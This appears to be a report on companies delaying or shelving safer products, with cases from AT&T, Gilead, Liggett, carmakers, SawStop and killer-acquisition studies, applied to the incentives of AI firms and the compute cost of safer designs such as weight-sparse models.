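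AT&T ran the Bell System, which had a monopoly on American telephone service for much of the twentieth century. Its research arm, Bell Labs, was among the best in the world. When the engineer Clarence Hickman joined, his first job was to improve the telegraphone, a Danish device from around 1900 that recorded sound magnetically on steel wire. The wire had to run at about six feet per second. Hickman replaced it with thin steel tape and moved the magnets to face each other across it, which cut the speed to about nine inches per second and made the recordings much better. *Clarence Hickman #2* (Brady, 1999) reproduces a 1978 letter from Hickman to his great-niece.

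Hickman's recorder made a practical answering machine possible. For six months in 1934, people who called Bell Labs heard a recorded message and could leave one of their own, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How the Spread of the Answering Machine Got Put on Hold*. The following year, a machine about six feet tall in Hickman's office answered his phone when he was out.

AT&T did not offer Hickman's invention to customers. The historian Mark Clark learned why in the early 1990s, when he found Hickman's notebook and company memoranda in the Bell archives. The law professor Tim Wu made the findings widely known, for example in *Bell Labs and Centralized Innovation*, published in Communications of the ACM. According to Wu, AT&T ordered the Labs to stop all research into magnetic tape soon after Hickman demonstrated his invention.

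Executives feared the recorder itself more than the answering machine. One wrote in 1930 that if callers thought someone might be recording them, it "would greatly restrict the use of the telephone". Businessmen might worry that a recording could undo a written contract, and people with something to hide would stop calling. The published estimates are so far apart that they look like guesses. Wu's article gives an estimate that about two-thirds of calls were indecent or ethically dubious, while Smithsonian magazine puts the share of business at risk at up to a third, a figure it traces to a company that had tried and failed to sell the telegraphone in the United States.

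AT&T feared that its new product, the answering machine, would make its telephone service less attractive to everyone. This was not quite cannibalization in the usual sense, since nobody would have bought an answering machine in place of a telephone. AT&T also had a more conventional alternative to sell. Recording History's *AT&T's Response* describes how, from 1936, the company let small businesses forward their calls to answering services, where operators wrote down the messages, and leased those services their switchboards.

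This case meets the test for suppression more clearly than anything at Kodak. The machine worked for six months on real calls, and AT&T's managers knew about it. In internal memoranda from the time, they wrote that they held it back to protect telephone traffic. They may also have cared about their customers' privacy, but in the memoranda they worried about it mainly because customers who lost it would make fewer calls. They were wrong about that, since people kept using the telephone after recorders became common.

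### How long the delay lasted

Popular accounts exaggerate how long AT&T held back the answering machine. Gizmodo's *How Ma Bell Shelved the Future for 60 Years*, an extract from a book by Wu, counts the 60 years up to when Clark opened the archive. Hickman's work stayed obscure for that long, but AT&T began offering customers answering machines in the early 1950s, about 17 years after the trial at Bell Labs. Wu also gives a figure of almost 50 years, which runs to the 1980s, when Americans bought the machines in large numbers. An order from the 1930s cannot explain all of that delay, because early machines were bulky and AT&T went on restricting what customers could connect to their lines.

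The Labs' work on tape also did not stop completely or stay secret. Bell published a technical description of Hickman's method in the late 1930s, and according to Recording History the company later found a small market for its tape recorders while neglecting the technology. Clark's wording, quoted in the Gizmodo extract, is narrower than Wu's. He wrote that AT&T "refused to develop magnetic recording for consumer use" and discouraged others from developing and using it.

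AT&T could not keep magnetic recording out of the country either. European companies were selling telephone recorders in the 1920s. The Ipsophon, a Swiss answering machine for large offices, appeared in 1936 and reached the United States in the late 1940s, according to Recording History's *From Switzerland*. Much of the technology for modern tape came from Germany after the Second World War. Brush, an American firm, also asked several companies, including Kodak, to coat tape for it, but only Shellmar, which printed bread wrappers, agreed. Shellmar was supplying large quantities by the spring of 1946, according to ibm-1401.info's *Magnetic Tape Media for Digital Storage*, and 3M soon entered the business.

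Clark (1993) attributed the slow growth of magnetic recording in the United States to social and economic factors, including AT&T's opposition. That opposition most affected machines that had to be connected to a telephone. For years AT&T prohibited customers from using answering machines made by other companies, and in 1946 an American who owned a tape recorder still needed AT&T's permission to use it to answer calls. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulated AT&T, supported the prohibition.

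### Why AT&T could wait and Kodak could not

In 1976 Kodak sold about 90% of the film and 85% of the cameras in the United States. By market share it looked almost as secure as AT&T. But its strength was in film, and other companies could make filmless cameras without its permission. Sony demonstrated an electronic camera in August 1981, and Canon put one on sale in 1986. In 1987 Kodak introduced a range of equipment for electronic pictures, but left out an electronic camera it had developed. Kodak never sold that camera, but buyers could get electronic cameras from its rivals.

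Kodak held fundamental patents on digital cameras, and in the 2000s it used them to collect license fees from the companies that were replacing film. The fees became an important source of income, but they did not stop digital cameras from spreading.

AT&T also faced outside inventors, some of them earlier than Hickman. But an answering machine is useless without a telephone line, and AT&T decided what could be attached to the line, so it could reject its own engineers' designs and block everyone else's. It lost that control only under outside pressure, first from a 1956 antitrust settlement that opened up Bell's patents and later from regulators who opened the network to other firms' equipment.

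AT&T also complicates Arrow's theory that a secure monopolist will be slow to invent. Bell Labs invented the transistor, and Galambos (2011), in *Theodore N. Vail and the Role of Innovation*, says that AT&T's long record of innovation seems to defy conventional theories of the firm. Wu argues that the Labs could never have invented anything that threatened the telephone business, but Wu's own article includes a counterexample, Hickman's recorder. AT&T let its scientists invent freely, and its managers then decided which inventions to release to the public.

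Leading AI companies are closer to Kodak than to AT&T, since none of them can stop the others from building a safer model. But some safety tools have to be attached to an existing model, as an answering machine has to be attached to a telephone line. An outside firm selling a monitor for the internal workings of OpenAI's best model would need access that only OpenAI can give. Over such tools, each company has a limited form of the control AT&T had, though its customers, unlike AT&T's, can switch to a competitor.

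### What famous cases leave out

The Kodak and AT&T cases show that managers sometimes hold back a workable product to protect an old one, but not how often, because people remember these two companies for how their stories ended. If historians have found ten convincing cases of shelving, those could come from twenty decisions or two thousand.

The historical record can make suppression look either rarer or more common than it was. Clark learned of the AT&T memoranda because they survived in an archive that he could use. A company that suppressed an invention and threw away the papers would not appear in any history. But firms also shelve prototypes all the time because they look unpromising, and most of them are. Sasson's 1975 camera is famous because digital photography succeeded, and nobody would accuse Kodak of hiding it if the technology had failed.

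Companies that successfully replace their own products get even less attention, and Kodak was once one of them. In 1888 it was called the Eastman Dry Plate and Film Company, after the glass plates that photographers used at the time. That year George Eastman introduced the first Kodak, a $25 camera loaded with enough film for 100 pictures. Film displaced glass plates, and in 1892 he renamed the company after the camera.

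When Eastman took up photography, Rochester had about 89,000 people and only two other amateur photographers, so he had few plate sales to lose and a huge number of new customers to win. His successors had more to lose. A century later, almost every American family already owned a film camera, and many people who bought a digital one would stop buying Kodak's film.

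## Safer drugs, cigarettes, cars and saws that came late

When a company delays a safer product, people can be injured by the older one in the meantime. About 24,000 people with HIV sued Gilead Sciences, an American drug company, saying they were injured because it had put off a less harmful drug to protect sales of the one they were taking. In August 2026 the California Supreme Court ended their case before any trial.

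### Gilead's two HIV drugs

Both drugs deliver tenofovir, a substance that stops HIV from reproducing. Pure tenofovir does not work when swallowed, and injecting it makes kidney function decline rapidly. Gilead, which obtained exclusive rights to it for HIV in 1991, therefore developed versions that work as pills. The first, tenofovir disoproxil fumarate (TDF), went on sale as Viread after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in October 2001. Drugs based on tenofovir have saved a great many lives, but TDF can reduce kidney function and bone density, as Bloomberg Law's *Gilead Case Could Reshape Drug Liability* (2026) notes.

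The second version was tenofovir alafenamide fumarate, or TAF. The patients' lawyers wrote in *Plaintiffs' Answering Brief on the Merits* (Graham, Kershaw and colleagues, 2024) that TAF had the same effect on the virus with a tenth of the tenofovir. The kidneys would have about 90% less of it to filter.

In November 2001, a month after TDF's approval, Gilead applied to test TAF in people. It ran a 14-day trial with 30 participants, 20 on TAF and 10 on TDF. In 2004 it announced that it was stopping development of TAF. According to its press release, quoted by Techdirt, TAF lacked "a profile that differentiates it to an extent that supports its continued development".

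Gilead resumed work on TAF in 2010, ran the first large trial in 2013 and won approval in November 2015. Its patent on TDF expired in 2017. TAF has patent protection until 2031, according to CEPR's *Patent Monopolies Lead to Corruption #64,526* (2023).

The patients say TAF could have reached the market in 2006, nine years earlier than it did, but that probably overestimates the delay. Gilead took five years to get from resuming work to approval, so at the same speed an uninterrupted project would have finished in about 2009. That puts the delay at about six years, roughly the length of the pause.

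### What Gilead knew and what it stood to lose

Graham and colleagues based their account on Gilead's internal documents, including a detailed schedule for launching TAF in 2006 and predictions that it would "cannibalize" TDF. They said Gilead then decided to time the launch to the end of TDF's patent, "regardless" of how safe and effective TAF was. A New York Times investigation, reprinted in the NZ Herald, used some of the same documents. It reported that executives knew TAF might be less toxic to kidneys and bones, and that the documents repeatedly mention a "patent extension strategy".

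Gilead had much more to gain financially from launching TAF in 2015 than in 2006. While TDF was under patent, a patient who switched to TAF would have replaced one Gilead drug with another, which would have brought in little new money. Once cheap generic versions of TDF were about to appear, Gilead could avoid losing patients to them by moving those patients to TAF.

Gilead denies that it knew TAF was safer, or could have known without large trials. Its lawyers also cited a 2004 memo forecasting $1 billion in extra revenue over six years if TAF launched in 2008. In a filing quoted in The New York Times' *How Gilead Profited by Slow-Walking a Promising H.I.V. Therapy* (2023), they wrote that a company "motivated by profit alone" would have hurried. Gilead told the California Supreme Court that the forecast assumed TAF would prove better than TDF. It said the small trial had not shown that,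 so TAF would have taken Viread's sales "without helping current patients or attracting new ones". Gilead says it returned to TAF because people with HIV were living longer, and aging itself weakens bones and kidneys.

The forecast helps Gilead less than it seems to. It suggests that launching in 2008 would have been profitable, but the patients accuse Gilead of waiting because a later launch would be even more profitable. The forecast stops in 2013, so it leaves out the years the alleged strategy was about, those after TDF's patent expired.

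Gilead's explanation also describes the replacement effect well. By its own account, Gilead saw no reason to hurry with a drug that would sell mostly to people who already bought TDF. The disagreement is about whether Gilead believed TAF was safer. A two-week trial is far too short to reveal slow damage to bones and kidneys, so Gilead could not have been sure. But the much lower dose was a good reason to expect less damage and to run a longer trial.

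Gilead's exclusive rights prevented any other company from developing TAF. Without them, a newcomer would very likely have gone ahead, even though it would have had to compete with TDF. Gilead estimated in the 2000s that completing the trials and bringing TAF to market would cost about $100 million. Fewer than one in eight drugs that enter human trials win approval, and at those odds a newcomer would break even if it expected success to bring a profit of about $800 million. Sales of TDF-based drugs reached $10.7 billion in 2016 alone. TAF also had better prospects than an average drug because it delivered a substance that already worked in patients.

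Gilead therefore meets part of the test for suppression, because it held TAF back and cannibalization was at least one of its reasons. But the patients conceded that the data from 2004 were not enough for approval, so Gilead could not yet sell TAF. No jury ever decided what Gilead knew. The case is most like the kind that the test was bound to miss, in which a company stops funding a safer design before anyone can be certain that it works.

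### Why the court found no duty

The patients argued that Gilead had been negligent in delaying TAF. They did not claim that TDF was defective or that Gilead should have withdrawn it, and some patients and doctors still prefer it. A California appeals court allowed the negligence claim to go forward in 2024, but the state's Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to one on August 3, 2026. Groban (2026), in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, wrote for the majority that drug makers owe users of a nondefective drug no duty of care when deciding whether and when to sell a possibly safer one.

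California law generally requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure others. Courts can exempt a whole category of conduct if the harm is hard to foresee or if liability would be bad policy. Groban assumed for the sake of argument that the general rule might cover Gilead's decision, then made such an exception.

On foreseeability, Groban argued that a company cannot know from early trials that a new drug is safer. Only about a third of the drugs in mid-stage trials go on to large ones, and only 25% to 30% of those do well enough to move toward approval. The FDA must then approve the drug, and a doctor must choose it for the particular patient. With so many uncertain steps, Groban considered the decision to stop development too remote from the patients' injuries.

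On policy, he argued that a duty could make patients less safe. Drug companies routinely test backup drugs in case the main one fails. If a promising early result could later be used against them in court, they might skip the test, or hold back a lifesaving drug until they had studied every alternative to it. They might also spend more on small improvements to existing drugs and less on untreated diseases, because nobody could sue them for failing to invent a first treatment.

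The point about backup drugs applies well beyond medicine. If the law punishes a company for shelving a safer design it has tested, the company can avoid punishment by not testing safer designs.

Justice Evans, the lone dissenter, replied that recognizing a duty of care would not decide the case, because Gilead could still have persuaded a jury that it had good reasons to wait, such as needing the money for a more urgent disease. Juries already weigh difficult scientific evidence in cases about asbestos and medical malpractice. She also objected that the majority had decided a question of fact, what a company can know before large clinical trials, without hearing the evidence at a court trial. Graham and colleagues had pointed out that the company decides when to run the large clinical trial, so if it is safe from lawsuits until then, it can stay safe by delaying that trial.

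The majority and the dissent also disagreed about incentives. Groban noted that the patients had said drug makers have "ample" reasons to release safer products, such as winning market share. Evans answered that those reasons are weak when one company holds the patents on both the old drug and its replacement, because its patients can't switch to a competitor. Arrow's theory supports her, since a safer drug from Gilead would mostly have replaced the company's own sales. Evans can be right about the incentives even if Groban is right that juries are a poor tool for correcting them.

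In its statement *California Supreme Court Decision Leaves Thousands of People Living with HIV* (2026), PrEP4All, which campaigns for access to HIV drugs, accused Gilead of putting profit before patients' safety and criticized the court for letting the company escape accountability.

### What the ruling leaves open

The court did not decide whether a manufacturer can ever be liable for negligence when its product has no defect. Chief Justice Guerrero agreed with the result but would have held that a patient or customer must prove a defect in every industry.

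It also did not directly decide what happens when a company shelves a drug that has already passed large trials. In *California Supreme Court Rejects a “Duty to Innovate” for Drug Manufacturers*, Gibson Dunn expects the next lawsuits to test this point, but thinks most of the majority's reasoning would still favor the company. The firm represented industry groups that supported Gilead. Evans, who sympathized with the other side, also read the majority as protecting companies even at that stage.

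It is also unsettled whether the patients' theory applies outside the drug industry. Groban warned that it could expose a carmaker to lawsuits for not fitting automatic emergency braking sooner, even if its cars were reasonably safe. Evans thought the comparison was poor because drivers can buy another make of car. By her reasoning, AI companies look more like carmakers than like Gilead, since most of their customers can switch.

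The ruling does not affect older kinds of lawsuit. A patient can still argue that a drug was negligently designed and cite a better design as evidence. A company that misleads people about what it knows can be sued for fraud or under consumer protection law. Gilead won partly because the patients had conceded that TDF was an acceptable product, and a company whose existing product is defective would not have that defense. How such rules apply to AI is a separate question.

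### A cigarette that caused fewer tumors in mice

Liggett, one of the smaller American cigarette companies, worked on a less carcinogenic cigarette for more than a decade under the name XA. Its scientists painted tar from cigarette smoke on the skin of mice and counted the tumors. When they added palladium, a metal often used as a catalyst, and magnesium nitrate to the tobacco, the tar caused far fewer tumors. Liggett patented the method in 1977 and considered marketing the cigarette under the brand name Epic, but never sold it.

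The best-known explanation comes from James Mold, the researcher who said his superiors saw a safer cigarette as an indictment of their other brands. He testified for the plaintiff in *Cipollone v. Liggett*, a lawsuit over a smoker's death that went to trial in 1988. He said company lawyers took over the project's meetings and records. He also said Liggett's president had told him that someone at Philip Morris, a much bigger rival, had threatened to hit back hard if Liggett sold such a product.

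Liggett argued that experiments on mouse skin did not prove the cigarette would be safer for people. That is scientifically fair, and it makes the first part of the test uncertain, because XA could be made and smoked but nobody had shown that it would prevent cancer in humans. The argument also suited an industry that denied that cigarettes caused cancer at all, since selling XA as safer would have implied that ordinary cigarettes were harmful.

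Liggett is unlikely to have held back XA to protect sales of its other cigarettes. By the late 1970s it had only a few percent of the American market, so most buyers of a successful XA would have come from its rivals. A small company would normally want to launch such a distinctive product. That makes Mold's explanation more believable, because even a small company could face ruinous lawsuits over the cigarettes it had already sold. If his testimony is accurate, XA is the clearest example in this section of a company holding back a safer design because launching it would have looked like an admission that its existing cigarettes were dangerous.

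### Carmakers and smog

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It accused them of having agreed, since 1953, not to compete in developing and installing pollution-control equipment for cars. Under the alleged agreement, the companies shared their patents and no company would announce or fit a new device before the others were ready.

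One of the devices, a simple one, sends fuel vapor and exhaust gas that leak past an engine's pistons back into the engine to burn. Older cars released them into the air. The companies fitted the device to new cars in California from the 1961 models, but waited until the 1963 models to do so nationwide. The government alleged that they could have fitted it nationwide a year earlier and had agreed not to.

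Cleaning the exhaust itself was harder. California law would require exhaust controls once the state approved at least two workable devices. In 1964 the carmakers told the state they could not be ready before the 1967 models. The state then approved four devices from outside suppliers, which triggered the requirement a year sooner. The carmakers met it with their own systems.

The companies denied any conspiracy. They said that sharing patents had sped up the work and kept any one firm from monopolizing a remedy for smog. They settled before trial later in 1969 and admitted nothing. The settlement banned them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and required them to license their existing patents in the field without charge.

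The device for controlling leaking gases passes the first two parts of the test, since the companies were already selling it in California. That they agreed to hold it back elsewhere is still only an allegation, but they were suddenly able to meet the earlier exhaust deadline, which makes their predictions look unreliable.

The carmakers' motive was different from Gilead's. Pollution controls raised the price of a car, while the cleaner air went to everyone in the city, so a carmaker that added them alone risked losing buyers to rivals with cheaper cars, which is business stealing. The controls would not have taken sales from a more profitable car by the same maker. A newcomer would have had the same problem, and the outside suppliers had a market only because California's law created one.

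An agreement would have protected the companies from regulators, who could have required a device of them all once one company had shown that it worked. Fear of losing buyers does not explain why they would need an agreement, since it already gave each company a reason to hold back.

### The saw that stops

A table saw has a spinning blade that sticks up through a flat table, and in the United States about 30,000 people a year go to an emergency room after touching the blade. Around 1999 Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer with a doctorate in physics, invented a way to stop the blade when it touches skin, which he demonstrated with hot dogs. His saw runs a weak electrical signal through the blade. Skin conducts electricity much better than dry wood, so a touch changes the signal, and a spring then pushes a block of aluminum into the teeth. The blade stops within about five thousandths of a second,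 usually leaving only a small cut.

Gass offered to license the invention to the established saw makers. Ryobi nearly signed in 2002, but the deal fell through, and none of the other large companies took a license. Gass and his partners founded their own company, SawStop, and began selling saws in 2004.

The makers objected that the system would add a lot to the price of the cheapest saws, some of which cost less than $200. Wet wood could set it off by mistake, and each time it fired the owner had to replace the brake and usually the blade. Gass also wanted a royalty that could rise to 8%. These objections are serious for cheap saws but weaker for the expensive ones that workshops and schools buy, and SawStop built a successful business by starting with those.

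SawStop later sued the makers, alleging that they had agreed in 2001 that none of them would take a license. According to SawStop, they feared that if one of them sold the safer saw, people injured by the others' saws could use it as evidence in court. A federal appeals court let part of the case proceed in 2015, but it failed in 2018 because SawStop had sued too late. No court decided whether the makers had made such an agreement.

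They had grounds for the fear. In 2010 a Boston jury awarded $1.5 million to Carlos Osorio, who had badly injured his hand on a Ryobi saw, after hearing that Gass's technology could have prevented the injury. An appeals court upheld the award. Osorio argued that the saw he had used was badly designed and pointed to a better one, which is the kind of claim that the California court left available in the Gilead case.

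The test fits the established makers only loosely, because the safer design came from outside. They turned down a prototype in 2001, and after 2004 they declined to copy a product that customers could already buy from someone else. Price competition is enough to explain why they left the brake off cheap saws. Fear of lawsuits may have played a part with the other saws. Cannibalization probably mattered little, because a maker could have charged more for a saw with the brake and kept the customer.

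SawStop, originally a newcomer, also resisted the technology's spread at times once it had an established product to defend. When Bosch launched a saw in 2015 with its own way of protecting fingers, SawStop used its patents to have imports of the saw blocked.

Those patents also complicated the attempt to require the technology by law. Gass petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency for household products, in 2003. In 2017 the agency proposed requiring that table saws cut no deeper than 3.5 millimeters into a finger that approaches at a set speed. It revised the proposal in 2023. Other makers objected that the rule would give SawStop a monopoly, and in 2024 SawStop offered to give up a key patent once a rule took effect. At the start of 2025, more than 21 years after the petition, the agency had not issued a final rule.

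## What studies of many firms find

The drug industry is a good place to study how often companies end promising projects to protect their own products, because commercial databases track each experimental drug from its early stages, even when its owner changes.

### Drugs that buyers dropped

Besides shelving its own inventions, a company can buy a competing one and shelve it. Questcor, an American drug company, had a monopoly with Acthar, a treatment for rare conditions such as infantile spasms. In 2013 it bought the US rights to Synacthen, a synthetic competitor that was still in development, and did not develop it. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, accused Questcor of thwarting a challenge to its monopoly.

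In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) tried to estimate how common such purchases are. They followed 16,015 drug projects that 4,637 companies started between 1989 and 2010. About 22% of the projects belonged to companies that another firm later bought. Nearly a quarter of these bought projects overlapped with the buyer's own work, meaning the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same condition in the same way. For example, two blood pressure drugs overlap only if they lower blood pressure by the same route, such as blocking the same channel in cells.

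For each year, the economists checked whether a project showed any sign of progress, such as a new clinical trial or patent application. Drug projects often stall whoever owns them, so a drop in progress after a purchase doesn't show that the purchase caused it. The economists therefore compared overlapping projects with similar ones whose buyers had no competing drug, and with projects that nobody bought. Before the purchase, both groups of bought projects progressed at similar rates. Afterwards, the overlapping ones were 23.4% less likely to show progress in a given year than the other bought projects, though the data are consistent with a drop anywhere from 2% to 45%.

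Most of this gap came from projects that stopped permanently right after the purchase. As the replacement effect predicts, the gap was concentrated in markets with few competing drugs, where a buyer has the most profit to protect. It was also larger when the patent on the buyer's own drug had more than five years left, though that result comes from a small sample and disappears in one version of the calculation. Gilead's patent on TDF had about 13 years left when the company stopped work on TAF.

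Cunningham and colleagues then estimated how many killer acquisitions would produce such a gap. In a given year, about 17.5% of the bought projects without overlap showed progress, compared with 13.4% of those with overlap. If some buyers of overlapping projects wanted only to end them, and the rest were as likely to make progress as buyers without overlap, 23.4% of overlapping purchases would have to be killer acquisitions to bring the average down to 13.4%. Overlapping purchases were 22.7% of the total, so killer acquisitions would be 5.3% of all purchases, or about 46 a year. With unbought projects as the benchmark, the estimate rises to 7.4%, or 63 a year, which still leaves more than nine in ten purchases with some other purpose.

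The economists tested several innocent explanations for the gap. One was that buyers kept the best of a seller's drugs and dropped the rest, but the gap was larger when the seller had only one drug. Another was that buyers wanted the seller's scientists, but only 22% of the inventors went to work for the buyer. Buyers also didn't seem to be picking up failing companies cheaply, since they paid about as much for overlapping projects as for others.

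American companies must report acquisitions above a certain size to the competition authorities in advance. Acquisitions clustered just below this threshold when the two companies' drugs overlapped, but not otherwise. Drugs from deals just below the threshold reached the market 1.8% of the time, compared with 9.1% for those just above it. These percentages are consistent with one launch among 56 drugs and six among 66, so the difference in launch rates is much weaker evidence than the clustering.

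*"Killer Acquisitions" in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, an article from the economic consultancy Economists Incorporated, objects that overlapping drugs are not always competitors. A pill and an injection that work the same way may not compete, while two antidepressants that work differently may compete for the same patient. The article also suggests that a buyer who already knows the field may realize sooner that a drug will fail. The tests on single-drug sellers do not rule out this explanation, but expertise alone would not explain why the gap appears mainly where competition is weak. Most experimental drugs never reach patients, so it is unclear how many useful medicines killer acquisitions have prevented. *Killing Innovation*, a law article, argues that so many overlapping purchases have harmless motives that stricter review would probably not stop the harmful ones.

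### Why hard disk makers moved late

The drug study covers inventions that firms bought, while the hard disk industry provides evidence about firms' decisions to replace their own products. Each generation of drives used smaller disks than the last, and everyone in the industry knew roughly what was coming. Over four such changes, only about half of the incumbents ever made the new size, and those that did started about two years after the newcomers.

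In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2017) studied the change from the 5.25-inch hard drives used in desktop computers in the 1980s to the 3.5-inch drives that replaced them in the 1990s. An incumbent that waited to make the new drives might have been protecting its old sales, or it might have faced higher costs than a newcomer. Sales records alone cannot show which reason applied, so Igami built a mathematical model of the industry from 1981 to 1998.

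Igami used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers swapped one size for the other, and therefore how many old drives a new one would displace. From this, he calculated what each firm would earn with any given number of rivals. He then estimated the costs of launching the new drives that best explained when firms had entered, switched or quit.

Igami used the model to rerun the industry's history, changing one factor at a time. He removed cannibalization by splitting each incumbent into two independent firms, one that made only old drives and one that could launch new drives without caring about the old ones. He removed pre-emption by having firms ignore the effect of their own moves on their rivals, so none rushed to launch new drives to keep others out. In a third run, he gave incumbents and newcomers the same launch costs.

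Igami measured the gap by comparing the share of newcomers that had adopted the new drives by each year with the share of incumbents, and averaging the difference over several years. A draft, Igami (2013), gives these results:

| Simulated industry | Average gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All motives present | 10.3 |
| Cannibalization removed | 5.3 |
| Pre-emption removed | 16.5 |
| Same launch costs for everyone | 51.7 |

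Without cannibalization, the gap shrinks by about half. The published version attributes at least 57% of it to cannibalization.

The simulations also support Gilbert and Newbery's argument that incumbents hurry to pre-empt rivals, because without that motive incumbents would have been even slower to adopt the new drives. Their yearly adoption rate in the model peaked at 37% shortly before 1988, when demand for the drives was about to take off. It then fell to 1%, because about a dozen firms already made the drives and another producer could expect little profit. Launching the drives also cost incumbents less than half what it cost newcomers, which is evidence against the common view that large firms are late because they are clumsy.

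However, these launch costs are estimates that assume the firms chose sensibly. If managers were in fact stubborn or bad at forecasting, the model could attribute their mistakes to the wrong motive. The 57% figure also covers only one change of product in one industry.

Buyers still got the smaller drives, because newcomers sold them while many incumbents hesitated. The firms that made only 5.25-inch drives had disappeared by about 2000. An AI company that delayed a safer design might also disappear if customers wanted that design as much as computer makers wanted smaller drives.

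### Incumbents that do innovate

Some researchers dispute the idea that incumbents are poor innovators. In *The Incumbent's Curse?* (2000), the marketing scholars Rajesh Chandy and Gerard Tellis traced who introduced dozens of radical innovations in household durables and office products. Most came from small firms and newcomers before the Second World War, but from large firms and incumbents after it.

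Sood and Tellis later studied technologies that start out worse than the old ones on the qualities most buyers care about, but better on something that matters to a niche. Incumbents introduced these as often as newcomers did. A safer but less capable AI model would fit that description if some customers, such as hospitals, cared enough about safety.

Chandy and Tellis also surveyed managers in high-technology industries for *Organizing for Radical Product Innovation* (1998) and found that a firm's willingness to cannibalize its own products predicted radical innovation better than its size did. This suggests that incumbents differ a great deal and that some overcome the problem. But a survey cannot easily show whether the willingness or the innovation came first, since managers may find it easier to say they would replace an old product when they already have a promising new one.

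These findings are compatible with Igami's. Incumbents have many of the engineers and much of the money, so they may launch most new products but still launch them later than they would if they had no old sales to lose. A list of launched innovations also leaves out those that firms shelved. And some new products threaten old ones less than managers fear, because the two can sell side by side for years. The American Marketing Association's *Ensuring Market Entry or Survival During Disruptive Technology Innovation* (2021) says managers should plan for that possibility.

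### Start-ups that technology companies bought

Florian Ederer, one of the economists behind the drug study, has since looked for killer acquisitions in the technology industry. *Digital (Killer?) Acquisitions* (Ederer, Seibel and Simcoe, 2025) covers more than 1,000 purchases of start-ups by eight companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple. Later patents cited the bought patents more often than comparable ones, and citations from the buyers' own patents did not account for all of the increase. If the buyers had been burying inventions, one might expect later inventors to make less use of them.

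Patenting in a narrow field usually kept growing after a company bought a start-up in that field. Where no further purchases followed, patenting declined relative to fields with no purchases. Ederer and colleagues conclude that most of the deals were meant to complement the buyer's business, though they do not rule out individual killer acquisitions. Most of the start-ups had no patents, so the citation counts leave out most of the deals.

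Bottan and Gautier (2025), in *Trends in Big Tech's acquisition strategies*, tracked products instead of patents. Of 56 AI companies that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft bought between 2015 and 2021, 46 (82%) had products that were no longer available, compared with about 61% across all industries.

These figures do not show that the buyers were suppressing competition. A product counts as discontinued even if its technology is now part of one of the buyer's own products. Bottan and Gautier think that the buyers may have wanted the technology more than the products, or that young AI companies may fail more often. To tell these explanations apart, one would at least need to know how many similar AI companies closed without being bought.

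A start-up's work can also disappear through neglect after an acquisition, and for a safer AI design the result could be much the same as deliberate suppression. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Slack Acquisitions* argues that regulators should ask whether a buyer has a credible plan to fund and develop what it is buying.

### What carries over to AI

The owner of a drug can shelve it because patents and other exclusive rights keep competitors from developing it. Cunningham and colleagues cautioned that technology companies have weaker protection of this kind. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Are Killer Acquisitions A Threat* (2023) points out that rivals can often rebuild a software idea from scratch, and cites Google Docs as an example. Barnett's *"Killer Acquisitions" Reexamined* (2024) calls the alarm about killer acquisitions in digital markets "economic hyperbole".

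Methods for making AI safer are especially hard to suppress once researchers have published them, as OpenAI did with its sparse models. Researchers also take what they know to other companies. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI. In the study by Ederer and colleagues, more than half of the acquired start-ups' employees had left the buyer within three years. The acquired patents received fewer citations when more employees stayed, which suggests that departing employees help spread the technology. Some employers use non-compete clauses to stop staff from joining or founding a rival, and Igami (2011) noted that these can keep newcomers out of an industry. But California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, generally does not enforce them.

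Unpublished results, trained models and computing power are easier to keep from competitors. A researcher who leaves with an idea for a more interpretable model may be unable to train one large enough to compete. A company could also slow a safer design by hiring the few people who understand it and giving them other work.

Competition weakens a company's motive to suppress a rival product, as it seems to have done in the drug study. If OpenAI paid to keep a start-up's safer model off the market, it would protect Anthropic's and Google's sales as well as its own.

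Nobody seems to have measured what happens to AI safety and interpretability start-ups after a larger company buys them or hires most of their staff. Bottan and Gautier's figures cover AI companies in general and include no purchases by OpenAI or Anthropic. They also stop at deals made in 2021, before the recent boom in language models.

A single case is hard to interpret. In August 2025 Anthropic hired the founders and much of the team of Humanloop, whose software helped businesses test and monitor language models. Humanloop closed its platform the following month, so the deal coincided with the end of a product that could make AI safer to use. But the software helped businesses use models such as Claude, so Anthropic had little reason to see it as a threat to its sales and more likely wanted the engineers.

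A better test would copy the drug study. Researchers could compare safety start-ups bought by companies with a competing AI product to those that were bought by other firms, such as computer security companies, or stayed independent. Because most acquired AI products disappear anyway, researchers would need many deals to detect a difference, and there may not have been enough yet.

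## How much capability a safer AI design gives up

A company has little reason to hold back a safer design that works almost as well as its current product and costs about the same to run. How serious the incentive problem is therefore depends on the safety tax, which is the performance a safer design gives up and the extra it costs to run. Researchers have measured this tax for a handful of designs, and their results range from about 1% more computing to a thousand times as much.

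### Networks made mostly of zeros

OpenAI's weight-sparse models give up the most capability of these designs. Many researchers think that in an ordinary network each neuron helps represent many unrelated ideas, and each idea involves many neurons. This lets the network hold more ideas than it has neurons, but makes it hard to tell what any single neuron does.

Gao and colleagues tried to prevent this by removing connections during training. They started with a full network. After every adjustment to the weights, they kept only the largest ones in each part of the network and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. When each neuron has only a few connections, an idea cannot easily spread across many neurons, so it tends to end up in a few parts that a person can find.

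The team measured the 16-fold difference in circuit size by comparing a sparse and an ordinary model that predict text equally well, and counting the connections in each circuit. They also checked that the sparse models relied on these circuits to do the tasks. The models could still do the tasks with everything else switched off, but did much worse when only the circuit was switched off.

One circuit decided whether a list in computer code needed one closing bracket or two by averaging the open brackets over the whole text. From this, the team predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model add too few closing brackets. The model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

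Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. A request that costs a company one cent to answer with an ordinary model would cost $1 to $10 with a sparse one. Jan Leike counts doubling the work as a tax of 100%, so by his measure the tax here is at least 9,900%.

Some of this is waste that better engineering could reduce. Gao and colleagues still calculate updates for every weight, including those they then set to zero, and many neurons stop doing anything useful during training. But the team thinks networks with scattered zeros will probably never come close to the efficiency of ordinary ones.

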